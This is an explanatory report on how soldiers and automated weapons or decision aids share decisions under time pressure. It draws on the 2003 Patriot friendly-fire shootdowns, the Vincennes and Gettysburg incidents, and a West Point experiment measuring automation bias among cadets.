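# How soldiers and autonomous systems share decisions under time pressure

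## How a decision is divided between soldiers and machines

Human-machine teaming is the military term for people and machines working on the same task and depending on each other's actions. Examples include a squad that sends a small robot into a building and then moves based on the robot's video, and a gun crew whose computer marks targets on a screen. The US Army uses the term "human-machine integration" for building whole units this way.

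The Atlantic Council, in *Battlefield Applications for HMT* (2023), argued that the definition of human-machine teaming (HMT) should include software as well as robots, since armies also want algorithms to fuse data. Software that recommends or ranks options but does not act is called a decision-support system. Most writing on these ideas is doctrine, committee judgement and policy argument, with few measurements, so it is more useful for identifying questions than for answering them.

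### Why armies want such units

Mick Ryan was a major general running Australia's defence college when he wrote *Human-Machine Teaming for Future Ground Forces* (2018), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments. He predicted that ground forces would use tens of thousands of robots by mid-century and that AI would shape their commanders' decisions. He imagined a 2030 battlegroup of perhaps 250 to 300 soldiers with several thousand robotic systems. Breaking Defense, in *Allies Must Develop Own Robots, Not Just ‘Copy’ US* (2018), put that at roughly ten robots per human.

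Autonomous systems appeal to Australia partly because it has few people and a lot of ground to cover, and partly because they can speed up decisions. Sensors and data links deliver more information than staffs can absorb, and Ryan wrote in *How to Plan for the Coming Era of Human-Machine Teaming* (Defense One, 2018) that the human decision maker is becoming the slowest element. He expected armies to hand some functions to machines out of necessity.

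The US Army's first aim is to protect soldiers. Lt Col Jonathan Judy, an officer on its robotics programme, said in Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years* that the goal is for machines, rather than soldiers, to make first contact with the enemy. Briefing slides from the U.S. Army (2024) add endurance, persistence, lethality and depth. The US think tank SCSP (2024) gave a strategic reason as well, which is that rivals may match Western forces in quality while holding some advantages in mass. Cheap machines are one way to make up the difference, because armies can replace them far faster than tanks or jets. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a Geneva Centre for Security Policy study for the Swiss defence department, cites reports that Ukraine was losing over 10,000 drones a month.

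The Army also hopes that robots will reduce soldiers' workload, the attention and effort a task takes. Researchers measure workload by questionnaire, physiology or performance. Ryan was less sure that it would fall. He warned that an infantry soldier might have to answer for several air and ground vehicles while still doing a job in a human squad, and that the workload in combat would be severe. Much depends on the span of control, which is the number of machines one person can direct or supervise before performance falls. One soldier cannot control ten robots if each robot needs its own driver. Researchers have a formula for calculating the span of control.

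Ryan (2026) wrote that change had come faster than he anticipated. Yet one of his main examples, the ground vehicles that Ukraine sent into the attack at Lyptsi in December 2024, still needed human operators. Remote control took soldiers out of the line of fire, but operating the vehicles still took their attention.

### Moving, detecting and firing

An uncrewed ground vehicle is any land vehicle with nobody aboard, whether a person or the machine controls it. It is remotely operated if a person drives or aims it over a data link and the machine makes few or no choices of its own. An autonomous system selects and carries out some actions without a person directing each one, so calling a system autonomous means little unless those actions are specified. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies study of AI in US military operations, borrows two questions to specify them: "autonomy from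 whom, and autonomy to do what". A spacecraft that shuts itself down when it senses a fault has high autonomy for that act, while a soldier who may act only on an order has low autonomy for the act in question, regardless of his ability.

On the ground, it helps to consider moving, detecting and firing separately. A vehicle may steer itself along a track while a soldier watches its camera and controls its gun. Another may need a driver at all times but detect people in its video automatically. Armies have been more willing to automate driving than firing. When DefenceTalk reported on US Army trials of convoys in which driverless trucks follow a leader, the Army's position was that humans would stay in charge of any lethal decision by other autonomous systems. Driving is still difficult to automate. Rickli and colleagues note that land has far more obstacles than air and gives an enemy more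 ways to fool the software.

*How Will You Take the Shot?* lists the five steps US soldiers learn for shooting at a target they can see: detect an object, identify it, decide whether to shoot, engage it and assess the result. The Army wants every crew, team and squad to use one common process, according to Soldier Systems' *US Army Releases TC 3-20.31-040 Direct Fire Kill Chain*. The sequence for shooting down drones has different labels but a similar order. In The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, the unit confirms what the drone is, obtains final approval under the law and the rules of engagement, and only then sends the order to the weapon. The unit then assesses the result and can give an all-clear, shoot again or warn the sites under threat.

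Designers can put the boundary between person and machine in a different place at each step. Three typical arrangements show the range:

| Step | Remotely operated gun | Gun with target-marking software | Tank's active protection system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Soldier watches video | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Soldier | Machine suggests, soldier confirms | Machine |
| Decide | Soldier | Soldier | Machine, once the crew has switched it on |
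| Engage | Soldier aims and fires | Machine aims, soldier fires | Machine |
| Assess | Soldier | Soldier | Crew, afterwards |

When software selects and labels the objects a soldier looks at, it affects the decision to shoot even if the soldier makes that decision. If the software misses a man with a rocket launcher, nobody decides whether to shoot him, and if it labels a farmer as a fighter, the soldier starts from that label. A rule that only people may decide to shoot therefore does not by itself ensure human judgement about the target.

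The division of tasks can also change during a mission. The National Academies distinguish adaptable automation, whose level a person changes while the system is running, from adaptive automation, which changes its own level according to the time, the operator's state or some other trigger. With adaptive automation, a soldier may have to work out whether a task is currently theirs or the machine's before acting on it.

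Three phrases describe where a person stands in relation to an action:

- In the loop: a person must approve the action. Software draws a box round a figure in a robot's video, and the gun stays silent until a soldier fires it.
- On the loop: the machine acts and a person can stop it. A driverless truck follows its convoy while a soldier in the next vehicle holds a stop switch.
- Out of the loop: no person can intervene in time. A tank's active protection system shoots at incoming rockets. A rocket that leaves its launcher 150 m away and flies at 300 m/s arrives in half a second, and the crew's last real decision was to turn the system on.

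A single vehicle could fit all three descriptions, with people on the loop for its driving, in the loop for its gun and out of the loop for its rocket defence. The rocket defence also shows that people may exercise their judgement well before a system fires, which the US directive on autonomy in weapons allows for.

### The time budget

Whether a person who is formally in the loop can do anything useful there depends largely on how many seconds they have. Their time budget is the time left for human judgement after subtracting the time needed for sensing, transmission and weapon action from the total available.

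Suppose a sensor detects a drone 600 m from a platoon, flying straight at the soldiers at 15 m/s. It will arrive in 600 ÷ 15 = 40 seconds. The software takes 3 seconds to classify the drone, the data link takes 2 seconds to send the picture to the person who can approve a shot, and the gun needs 10 seconds to aim and intercept. That leaves 40 − 3 − 2 − 10 = 25 seconds for someone to notice the alert, look at the picture, ask whether a friendly unit has a drone up, and approve or reject the shot.

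If three drones arrive together and one approver handles all of them, the 25 seconds for approval allow about 8 seconds per drone, provided a separate gun is available for each. If a single gun has to fire three times in a row, aiming and interception take 30 of the 40 seconds, and the approver has to release the first shot within 5 seconds.

The machine's time stays fixed when the total shrinks, so small changes in the threat have large effects on the time left for people. Doubling the single drone's speed to 30 m/s halves the total to 20 seconds but cuts the time for people by four-fifths, from 25 seconds to 5. Spotting the drone at 300 m instead of 600 m has the same effect. If a commander wants to keep 10 seconds for a second shot, those seconds also have to come out of the time for people.

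A unit can gain time by detecting targets from farther away, shortening the machine's steps, or adding approvers. It can also make the decision earlier, for instance by declaring that any drone over a certain field in the next hour is hostile. This makes it possible to respond in time, but the unit has to judge the drone hostile before anyone has seen it.

A NATO working group, summarised by the National Academies, listed what a person needs for meaningful control of an AI system. The requirements include freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, enough understanding of the situation, the ability to predict the system's behaviour, and time to engage with it and alter that behaviour. An approver with 8 seconds is still "in the loop" by definition, but may well lack the time to meet the last requirement. Being on the loop is no easier, and the National Academies committee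 concluded that keeping track of the situation in fast on-the-loop operations will need "new breakthroughs" in how systems present information.

### Trusting too much and too little

A person short of time relies on the machine's answer, and can rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias is following a machine's output when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a soldier might shoot at a friendly vehicle because the screen labels it hostile, or a sentry might stop scanning the treeline because the detector is quiet. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output when it is right. Experiments, including one with West Point cadets, have measured how often automation bias occurs.

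Warning operators not to trust a machine too much tends to make them trust it too little, and vice versa. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier sorts 100 objects into hostile and harmless and gets 90 right. An operator who accepts every answer makes 10 mistakes. If her commander warns her about trusting computers, and she then overrules 20 of the answers without being able to tell which are wrong, on average she corrects 2 errors and reverses 18 correct answers, which leaves 26 mistakes. Telling her how good the software is would push her back toward accepting too much. Counting mistakes isn't enough either, because firing on a friendly patrol and missing an attack drone have different consequences.

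A soldier would benefit from some way to tell a machine's good answers from its bad ones. Calibrated trust means relying on the machine to a degree that matches its reliability in the current conditions. A classifier that gets 90 in 100 right on a clear morning may do far worse in smoke. Rickli and colleagues list training, experience, better interfaces and systems that show their reasoning among the things that improve calibration. Explanations can backfire, though. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI decision support, describes a "fluency trap" in which smooth output raises people's trust without improving their decisions. Healthcare was a main focus of the review, so its findings apply to soldiers only by analogy.

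Rickli and colleagues cite research finding that people defer to machine judgements more readily as a situation becomes more demanding, hurried and stressful. They also doubt the standard safeguard, the "graceful handoff", in which a machine that reaches its limits passes the task back to a person. The person has to be alert enough to notice that the machine has reached its limits, and then take over, when attention is scarcest. The National Academies write that decades of research show people often struggle to supervise automation, partly because they are poor at staying vigilant for long periods and partly because designers give them too little to do.

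### Teammate or tool

Armies use the word "team" loosely, which may do some harm if soldiers trust a machine partly because of what they think it is. In a 2018 concept note, Britain's Ministry of Defence described human-machine teaming as the effective integration of humans, AI and robotics into warfighting systems. The Australian Army's *From Tools to Teammates* similarly describes integrating soldiers and autonomous systems.

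Rickli and colleagues test the British wording on a common scene in current wars. An operator flies a drone, image-recognition software finds a target, and the operator or an artillery unit destroys it. The scene fits the wording because a human, a robot and AI are working together well. But the software has no model of what the operator is trying to do, cannot take over part of the job, and has no two-way exchange with anyone. They argue that if this is a team, the term has no analytical use. They prefer a scale from tool through collaborator to teammate. A remotely piloted surveillance drone is at the tool end. Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to flag objects in surveillance footage, is a little further along, and the "loyal wingman" aircraft that fly beside crewed jets are further still. Nothing in service had reached the teammate end, and in February 2024 they concluded that true human-machine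 teaming was "not yet a reality".

The National Academies define a team less strictly, as a group whose members have their own roles and depend on one another in pursuing a shared goal. By that definition a search dog can be a teammate, but a rifle, helmet or map cannot, however much a soldier relies on it. The committee compares AI systems to working animals throughout its report. The military has long worked with dogs and sea mammals, and nobody expects a dog to search the way its handler would or to give the orders. The committee says explicitly that calling a system a teammate does not imply that it is like a human or that humans give up any control. It concedes that present AI falls "substantially short" of an effective teammate, but wants to keep the word as a target for designers.

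Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist whose objection the committee published, thinks a perfect teammate is the wrong goal. He wrote in 2021 that the idea sounds appealing, but that designers may be unable to deliver it and users will be misled. He prefers the terms "supertools", "tele-bots" or "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves the person. Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington makes a similar argument in *Can AI Make the Team?*, published in Communications of the ACM. He considers it a mistake to call an AI a partner because doing so treats it as human.

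Both sides want people in charge, and neither claims that today's machines are good teammates. They disagree about how the word "teammate" affects the people who use it, which researchers are only now catching up on testing in experiments. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how an AI's role shapes people's acceptance of it, notes that adoption of the word has outpaced the evidence. Rickli and colleagues in Geneva demand humanlike social skills of a machine teammate, but a human-factors specialist told them that human teams are the wrong standard for machines. Their assessment of what AI can do is also well over two years old, though their point about war is less dated. Teams need steady communication, time and shared awareness, and jamming and fear take those away when soldiers need them most.

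In one experiment in the National Academies' review, a software agent joined two humans in a three-member crew controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. The agent could handle the restricted English the crew used, but it did not anticipate what the others needed to know. They had to keep asking for information, and the crew processed its targets more slowly. The humans then adopted the agent's habits, and coordination broke down across the whole crew.

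## Patriot missile crews in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times, the system presented a friendly aircraft, or a false radar track near one, as an incoming missile, and a person could have held fire.

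The evidence is incomplete, but good by the standards of wartime failures. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry examined the Tornado's wreckage, its data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board's findings. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, published a few pages on Patriot's performance and kept the full report classified. The closest account of the crews comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes how he warned the Army about the system's automatic mode in 1992 and was ignored. Hawley knows the subject better than almost anyone, but he also has an interest in showing that his warning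 was right.

### Two modes

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects, but an operator must authorise each shot (the operator is "in the loop"). In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it (the operator is "on the loop"). An operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

According to Hawley, the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where heavy automation made sense. Patriot works lower down, in cluttered airspace where misidentification is much more likely. In early studies, Hawley found Patriot's algorithms too "brittle" for ordinary air threats because they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded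 Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to work through every step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic. Hawley heard anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none ended in a shoot-down, and the Army came home confident in the system. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

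### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed this aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards the battery. The aircraft did not reply to an electronic query. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

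The crew had about one minute to decide. The rules of engagement let it fire in self-defence, and the British board found that the crew had complied with them. The board criticised the rules themselves and the software's classification criteria. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a Tornado descending towards Ali Al Salem met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

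The query that brought no reply used identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a transponder on the aircraft answers a coded radio signal. The Ministry of Defence summary describes problems with both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had checked the transponder before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches. The RAF had a procedure for flying home with a failed transponder, but the crew could use it only if they knew theirs had failed. The battery could send encrypted queries but had never loaded the codes for the simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though loading them would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

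The battery also lacked a full picture of the airspace. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, regardless of its software's mode. The board judged that a fuller picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

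DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a story from the US military's media service, reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, and five of the others concerned how the Army had programmed, equipped, trained or instructed the battery. The British list explains more, because the failed transponder would not have made the aircraft a target without the broad criteria and the doctrine of early firing.

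### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders left Patriot units in automatic mode but had them keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley infers that commanders wanted a second check before each engagement.

On 2 April, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, according to a Central Command summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The tactical director at the battalion's command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare the launchers. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. The Patriot missile destroyed an F/A-18 that Lt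 Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk.

Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. According to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database, which draws on the Central Command summary, a battery mistook the jet for a missile and the command centre designated its flight path as a missile track. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference produced a track where there was no object, and that the interceptor, which uses its own seeker for the last part of its flight, found the F/A-18 nearby. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that it had engaged an aircraft.

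The difference affects which remedy would work. Better IFF might have protected a jet that the system had misclassified, but it cannot correct a false track where there is no aircraft to answer a query. Reports from two batteries must have looked like confirmation, although interference could have produced the same error on both radars.

Hawley does not say how long the tactical director had, but he notes that ballistic missile engagements are often too short for a unit to seek permission from the Air Force. An operator could still have aborted the missile after launch. An Army board concluded that the evidence available at the time justified aborting it, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, because the people involved had done what the Army trained them to do. He also faults the standby rule, which made one order mean both "prepare"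 and "fire", so that the tactical director authorised the launch without realising it.

### Why the crews believed the screen

Patriot crews were defending against a rare threat in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, against some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, and put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. Patriot units also made two wrongful engagements, which is about one per 20,000 sorties but nearly one in five of their 11 engagements. When real targets are this scarce, an alarm can be untrustworthy even if the error rate is very low.

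Identification friend or foe (IFF) helped less than it should have. The Board wrote that the encrypted mode performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had ever pushed through a proper fix. If friendly aircraft often fail to reply, a missing reply is weak evidence that an object is hostile. Patriot's software nevertheless treated a missing reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile. A crew that saw the missile symbol and then noticed the missing reply might think it had two separate pieces of evidence, even though the software had already counted the missing reply when it classified the object as a missile.

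Training also encouraged crews to accept the classification. The British board found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Crews practised recognising generic threats, with little attention to the particular threats from Iraq or to spotting false alarms. An Army board later criticised the training for emphasising rote drills at the expense of critical thinking. Hawley adds that after 1991 the Army used less experienced crews and trained them for less time, on the common assumption that more automation requires less expertise. He thinks the opposite is usually true, because operators need to understand how a system reaches its answers to decide when to overrule it.

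Some soldiers in Iraq did not trust their equipment blindly. Another press article in the AI Incident Database quotes a CBS report in which operators saw spurious ballistic missiles on their screens and wondered whether they were real. But without a way to tell which tracks were false, they could not necessarily act on their doubts, and ignoring a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them.

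Staying alert was also difficult. Maj Gen Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, where the Army trains its air defenders, asked Hawley's laboratory how to make operators vigilant at the right moment when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Watching a machine that seldom requires intervention is called passive monitoring. Hawley points out that, besides causing boredom, automation gives operators more indicators to watch. Long stretches without an error make checking seem pointless, and operators' skills fade because they rarely use them. When something unusual happens, they notice it late and then have to work out what is going on before they can intervene sensibly.

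A crew with one minute to decide might spend much of it reconstructing the situation, but a simple time budget counts the whole minute as available for judgement. Simulator sessions can keep some skills fresh, but Hawley warns that it is hard to train for the extreme situations in which a skilled operator is most needed.

### Whether human control was a safeguard

Semi-automatic mode requires a person to approve each shot. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in this mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. The British account of the Tornado incident, in which the crew decided to fire and launched the missile, fits that description. In the F/A-18 incident, Patriot was in automatic mode and a person released the launchers. In both cases a person acted before the launch, but this did not correct the error.

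The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have chosen to wait. The board thought that a delay would probably have prevented the accident, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to engage early and believed that a missile was heading for its own radar. Without a reason to suspect that the target was an aircraft, the crew would have seen waiting as dangerous.

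People are involved in the decision to fire because they can bring in information the software lacks. In Hawley's diagram of a Patriot engagement, the radar detects and classifies, and humans then apply outside information and context. An operator who sees only the system's output has little basis for testing its conclusion. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little outside information or context. The Defense Science Board found this problem across the whole force. Data did not pass reliably between Patriot, radar aircraft and the Navy's ships, and a Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone".

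Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the Tornado's loss. That seems too strong, given that the crew had only a minute to decide and the British board documented other failures. The Defense Science Board was more cautious, describing complex chains of events and saying that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

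*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, offers a different explanation, which starts years before the war. It traces such accidents to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software, and uses the 2003 Patriot incidents as one of its four cases. It also describes an earlier Patriot malfunction in which the system tracked less precisely after long continuous use. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without a reboot. On this view, closer contact between users and contractors could have prevented the accident, but a better organisational culture in the Army could not have.

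Hawley borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's term "normal accidents" for failures that are bound to happen in complex systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways. This is in tension with his complaint that the Army ignored clear warnings. But he too criticises a development process in which engineers fix the requirements early and test the system with users only when it is almost too late to redesign it. Poor development and poor training are compatible explanations, since better development might have narrowed the classification criteria or separated "ready" from "fire", and better training might have helped crews cope with any remaining faults.

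It is also unclear how often human oversight worked. Investigators studied the two wrongful launches, but there is no public count of the false tracks on which crews correctly held fire. If operators rejected 50 during the war, their judgement was much better than these two cases suggest. Hawley's harsher conclusion, that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, is best read as a judgement about the crews' preparation. US law had long called for "positive human control" of some missile defences, but he says that in practice this could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

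Automation largely succeeded at its main task of missile defense. The Board judged eight of the nine engagements of Iraqi missiles successful and the ninth probably so, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. Hawley himself supports a high degree of automation against large salvos of ballistic missiles, where operators who insisted on checking everything could be overwhelmed.

### Aegis and the USS Vincennes

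Like Patriot, the US Navy's ship-based Aegis system can track, identify and engage a target automatically while a person retains the power to stop it. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to argue that an organisation's habits affect how far people trust a machine. The Army relied more on the system, while the Navy relied more on its sailors. Several qualified people work on identifying a radar track, even when Aegis is in an automatic mode, and a 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might malfunction. But the same manual said that if time was short and no correct reply came, the crew must assume that the contact was an enemy, which is much how Patriot's software treated a contact that did not reply.

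Comparing Aegis with Patriot doesn't isolate the effect of organisational habits, because the systems' designs also differ. Aegis crews can separately switch on automatic IFF queries, automatic identification and the removal of false tracks, while Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-none. This difference partly explains why Navy crews had more places to intervene.

The Navy's greater reliance on people did not prevent its worst case, on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American warship, the USS Stark, the year before. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. Their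 claim that Aegis showed a civilian aircraft is harder to interpret than their claim that it showed the aircraft climbing, because either a sailor or the software can assign a track's identity in Aegis.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) presents the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct output. According to the 2024 study, which has the same lead author, the crew did not seem to recognise the information. These errors need different remedies, because a crew that distrusts a correct display needs reasons to trust it, while a crew that misreads the display under stress needs a clearer one or more time. In either case, the correct information was available but people acted on the wrong version, the reverse of what happened with Patriot. A general instruction to be more sceptical of computers might have helped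 the Tornado crew but would not have helped the passengers on Flight 655.

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 during operations against the Houthis in Yemen, and a missile came close to a second aircraft. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the investigation's findings. Friendly tracks appeared where the crew had identified an anti-ship cruise missile, and a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. According to Task & Purpose, investigators called the shoot-down preventable and suggested that physiological and psychological factors may have reduced the watch team's grasp of events. Five minutes is several times as long as the Tornado crew had, so extra time alone does not guarantee that a crew will use it.

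### What changed, and whether it worked

The quickest change after Patriot shot down the F/A-18 was to the crews' authority to fire. The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before such approval can. Patriot units launched nothing more in Iraq and shot down no more friendly aircraft. No more Iraqi missiles came either, so nobody found out how many the rule would have let through. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

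The British recommendations dealt mainly with identification and airspace. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was implementing the recommendations. The US Defense Science Board called for repairs to encrypted IFF, safe corridors for returning aircraft and better data sharing between air defence systems. It also wanted new software, displays and training that would give operators more control over a battery.

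The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. It added oversight to engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught students how to query the system to confirm or reject a classification. These steps do more to calibrate crews' trust in the system than telling them to be careful. But the Army did not substantially lengthen the training, and its personnel practices still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

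There is little evidence that any of this reduced errors, and the evidence from tests is discouraging. In an assessment of Patriot's 2004 and 2005 tests, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, wrote that judging a battalion's performance required simulations with realistic numbers and types of targets, including friendly aircraft. Such simulations could reproduce the conditions that led to the crews' errors in Iraq. Hawley reported in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly when events did not go as planned and operators faced situations they had not trained for. He gives no rates, so we cannot tell whether the retrained crews made fewer mistakes than their predecessors.

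## West Point cadets taking advice from an algorithm

The Patriot investigations didn't establish how often soldiers catch a machine's mistakes. Experimenters can measure this because they decide when the machine is wrong and can count every response. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to classify pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy. The cadets then received advice, half of it wrong, and could change their answers. The advice supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst.

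The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as a comparison group of civilians. The researchers call this the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and suggest that military education helps reduce the bias. The evidence for the difference between the groups is stronger than the evidence for that explanation. The data also provide little evidence about the effects of time pressure, even though each cadet had only seconds to identify an aircraft. The related studies are also mostly experiments with mock decisions, plus one small Army survey.

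### The task

Cadets learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. They practised on five clear pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. Ten test rounds followed, with 10 or 7 seconds for each identification. In the first five rounds, which were easier, the pictures hid part of the aircraft but still showed enough to identify it. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be hidden completely.

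After each answer, the cadet received a message with an identification from a "team member". The message described the team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being in training. The researchers randomised the source, the description and whether the advice was right. The cadet then saw their first answer again and gave a final one. In about one in nine rounds, the message instead said that the team could not reach the cadet, and the first answer stood.

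All the cadets were taking a required course in international relations. The course director emailed 529 of them, and the 236 who finished the survey earned a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points, whether or not their answers were right.

In 2022, about 9,000 adults in nine countries did the same task for a survey reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). To form a comparison group similar to the cadets, Kahn and colleagues kept only the 702 who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

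### How often they followed wrong advice

The main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where a participant could check the advice against the picture.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
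| Predicted rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they are shares of all these trials, including those in which the AI was right. The predicted rates in the last row come from a statistical model that used only trials with wrong advice. Its 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The model adjusts for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and attitudes toward it, and accounts for repeated trials by the same person.

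The rate that matters most to a commander is how often wrong advice leads someone to abandon a right answer. That rate is probably higher than even 8.3%, because a cadet who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no right answer to abandon. Civilians probably made more mistakes of their own and so had fewer right answers to abandon, which means the true gap between the groups may be wider than the model's estimate.

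The cadets' result rests on only 20 trials, so at most 20 of the 236 cadets made a mistake by following the AI in the easier rounds. That is encouraging, but 20 cases are too few to show which cadets are vulnerable or what kind of mistake is most persuasive.

Participants also made little distinction between AI and human advice. According to the paper's text, cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. Members of the public changed theirs 12.1% and 11.1% of the time. The experiment may therefore have measured how readily people take advice from anyone. The paper gives the rate at which people followed wrong advice from the AI but not from humans, so it does not show whether cadets resisted a mistaken human colleague equally well.

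The description of the source influenced cadets more than it did the public. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the source was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence that cadets' trust is better calibrated. Cadets responded sensibly to what they read, but the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" source was wrong as often as the one in training. Patriot crews in Iraq faced a harder problem, because their system was less reliable in that airspace than their training had led them to believe.

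These switching rates are uncertain. The paper's tables show cadets changing their answers in 14% of trials with advice and the public in 23%, but its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Both sets of figures show cadets changing their answers much less often than the public, so that comparison is more reliable than the exact rates.

### What counted as algorithm aversion

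Cadets and civilians had almost the same measured rate of algorithm aversion, about 45%. Kahn and colleagues had expected less aversion among cadets, and concluded that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to take good advice. However, the 45% probably includes many trials in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start.

The paper says that its analysis was limited to trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but it includes about twice as many trials as that limit would leave. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 trials, and the paper analyses 516. Only about 260 would have been contradictions, because advice that is randomly right half the time contradicts half of all first answers, however accurate those answers are. The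 same calculation for the public gives about 1,560 trials with AI advice and 780 contradictions, and the paper analyses 1,592.

If all the trials were included, a cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, read that the AI agreed and kept the answer was counted as rejecting good advice. A cadet who identified every aircraft correctly would score about 50% for aversion, close to the maximum. The paper's finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias would then result largely from people seldom changing their answers.

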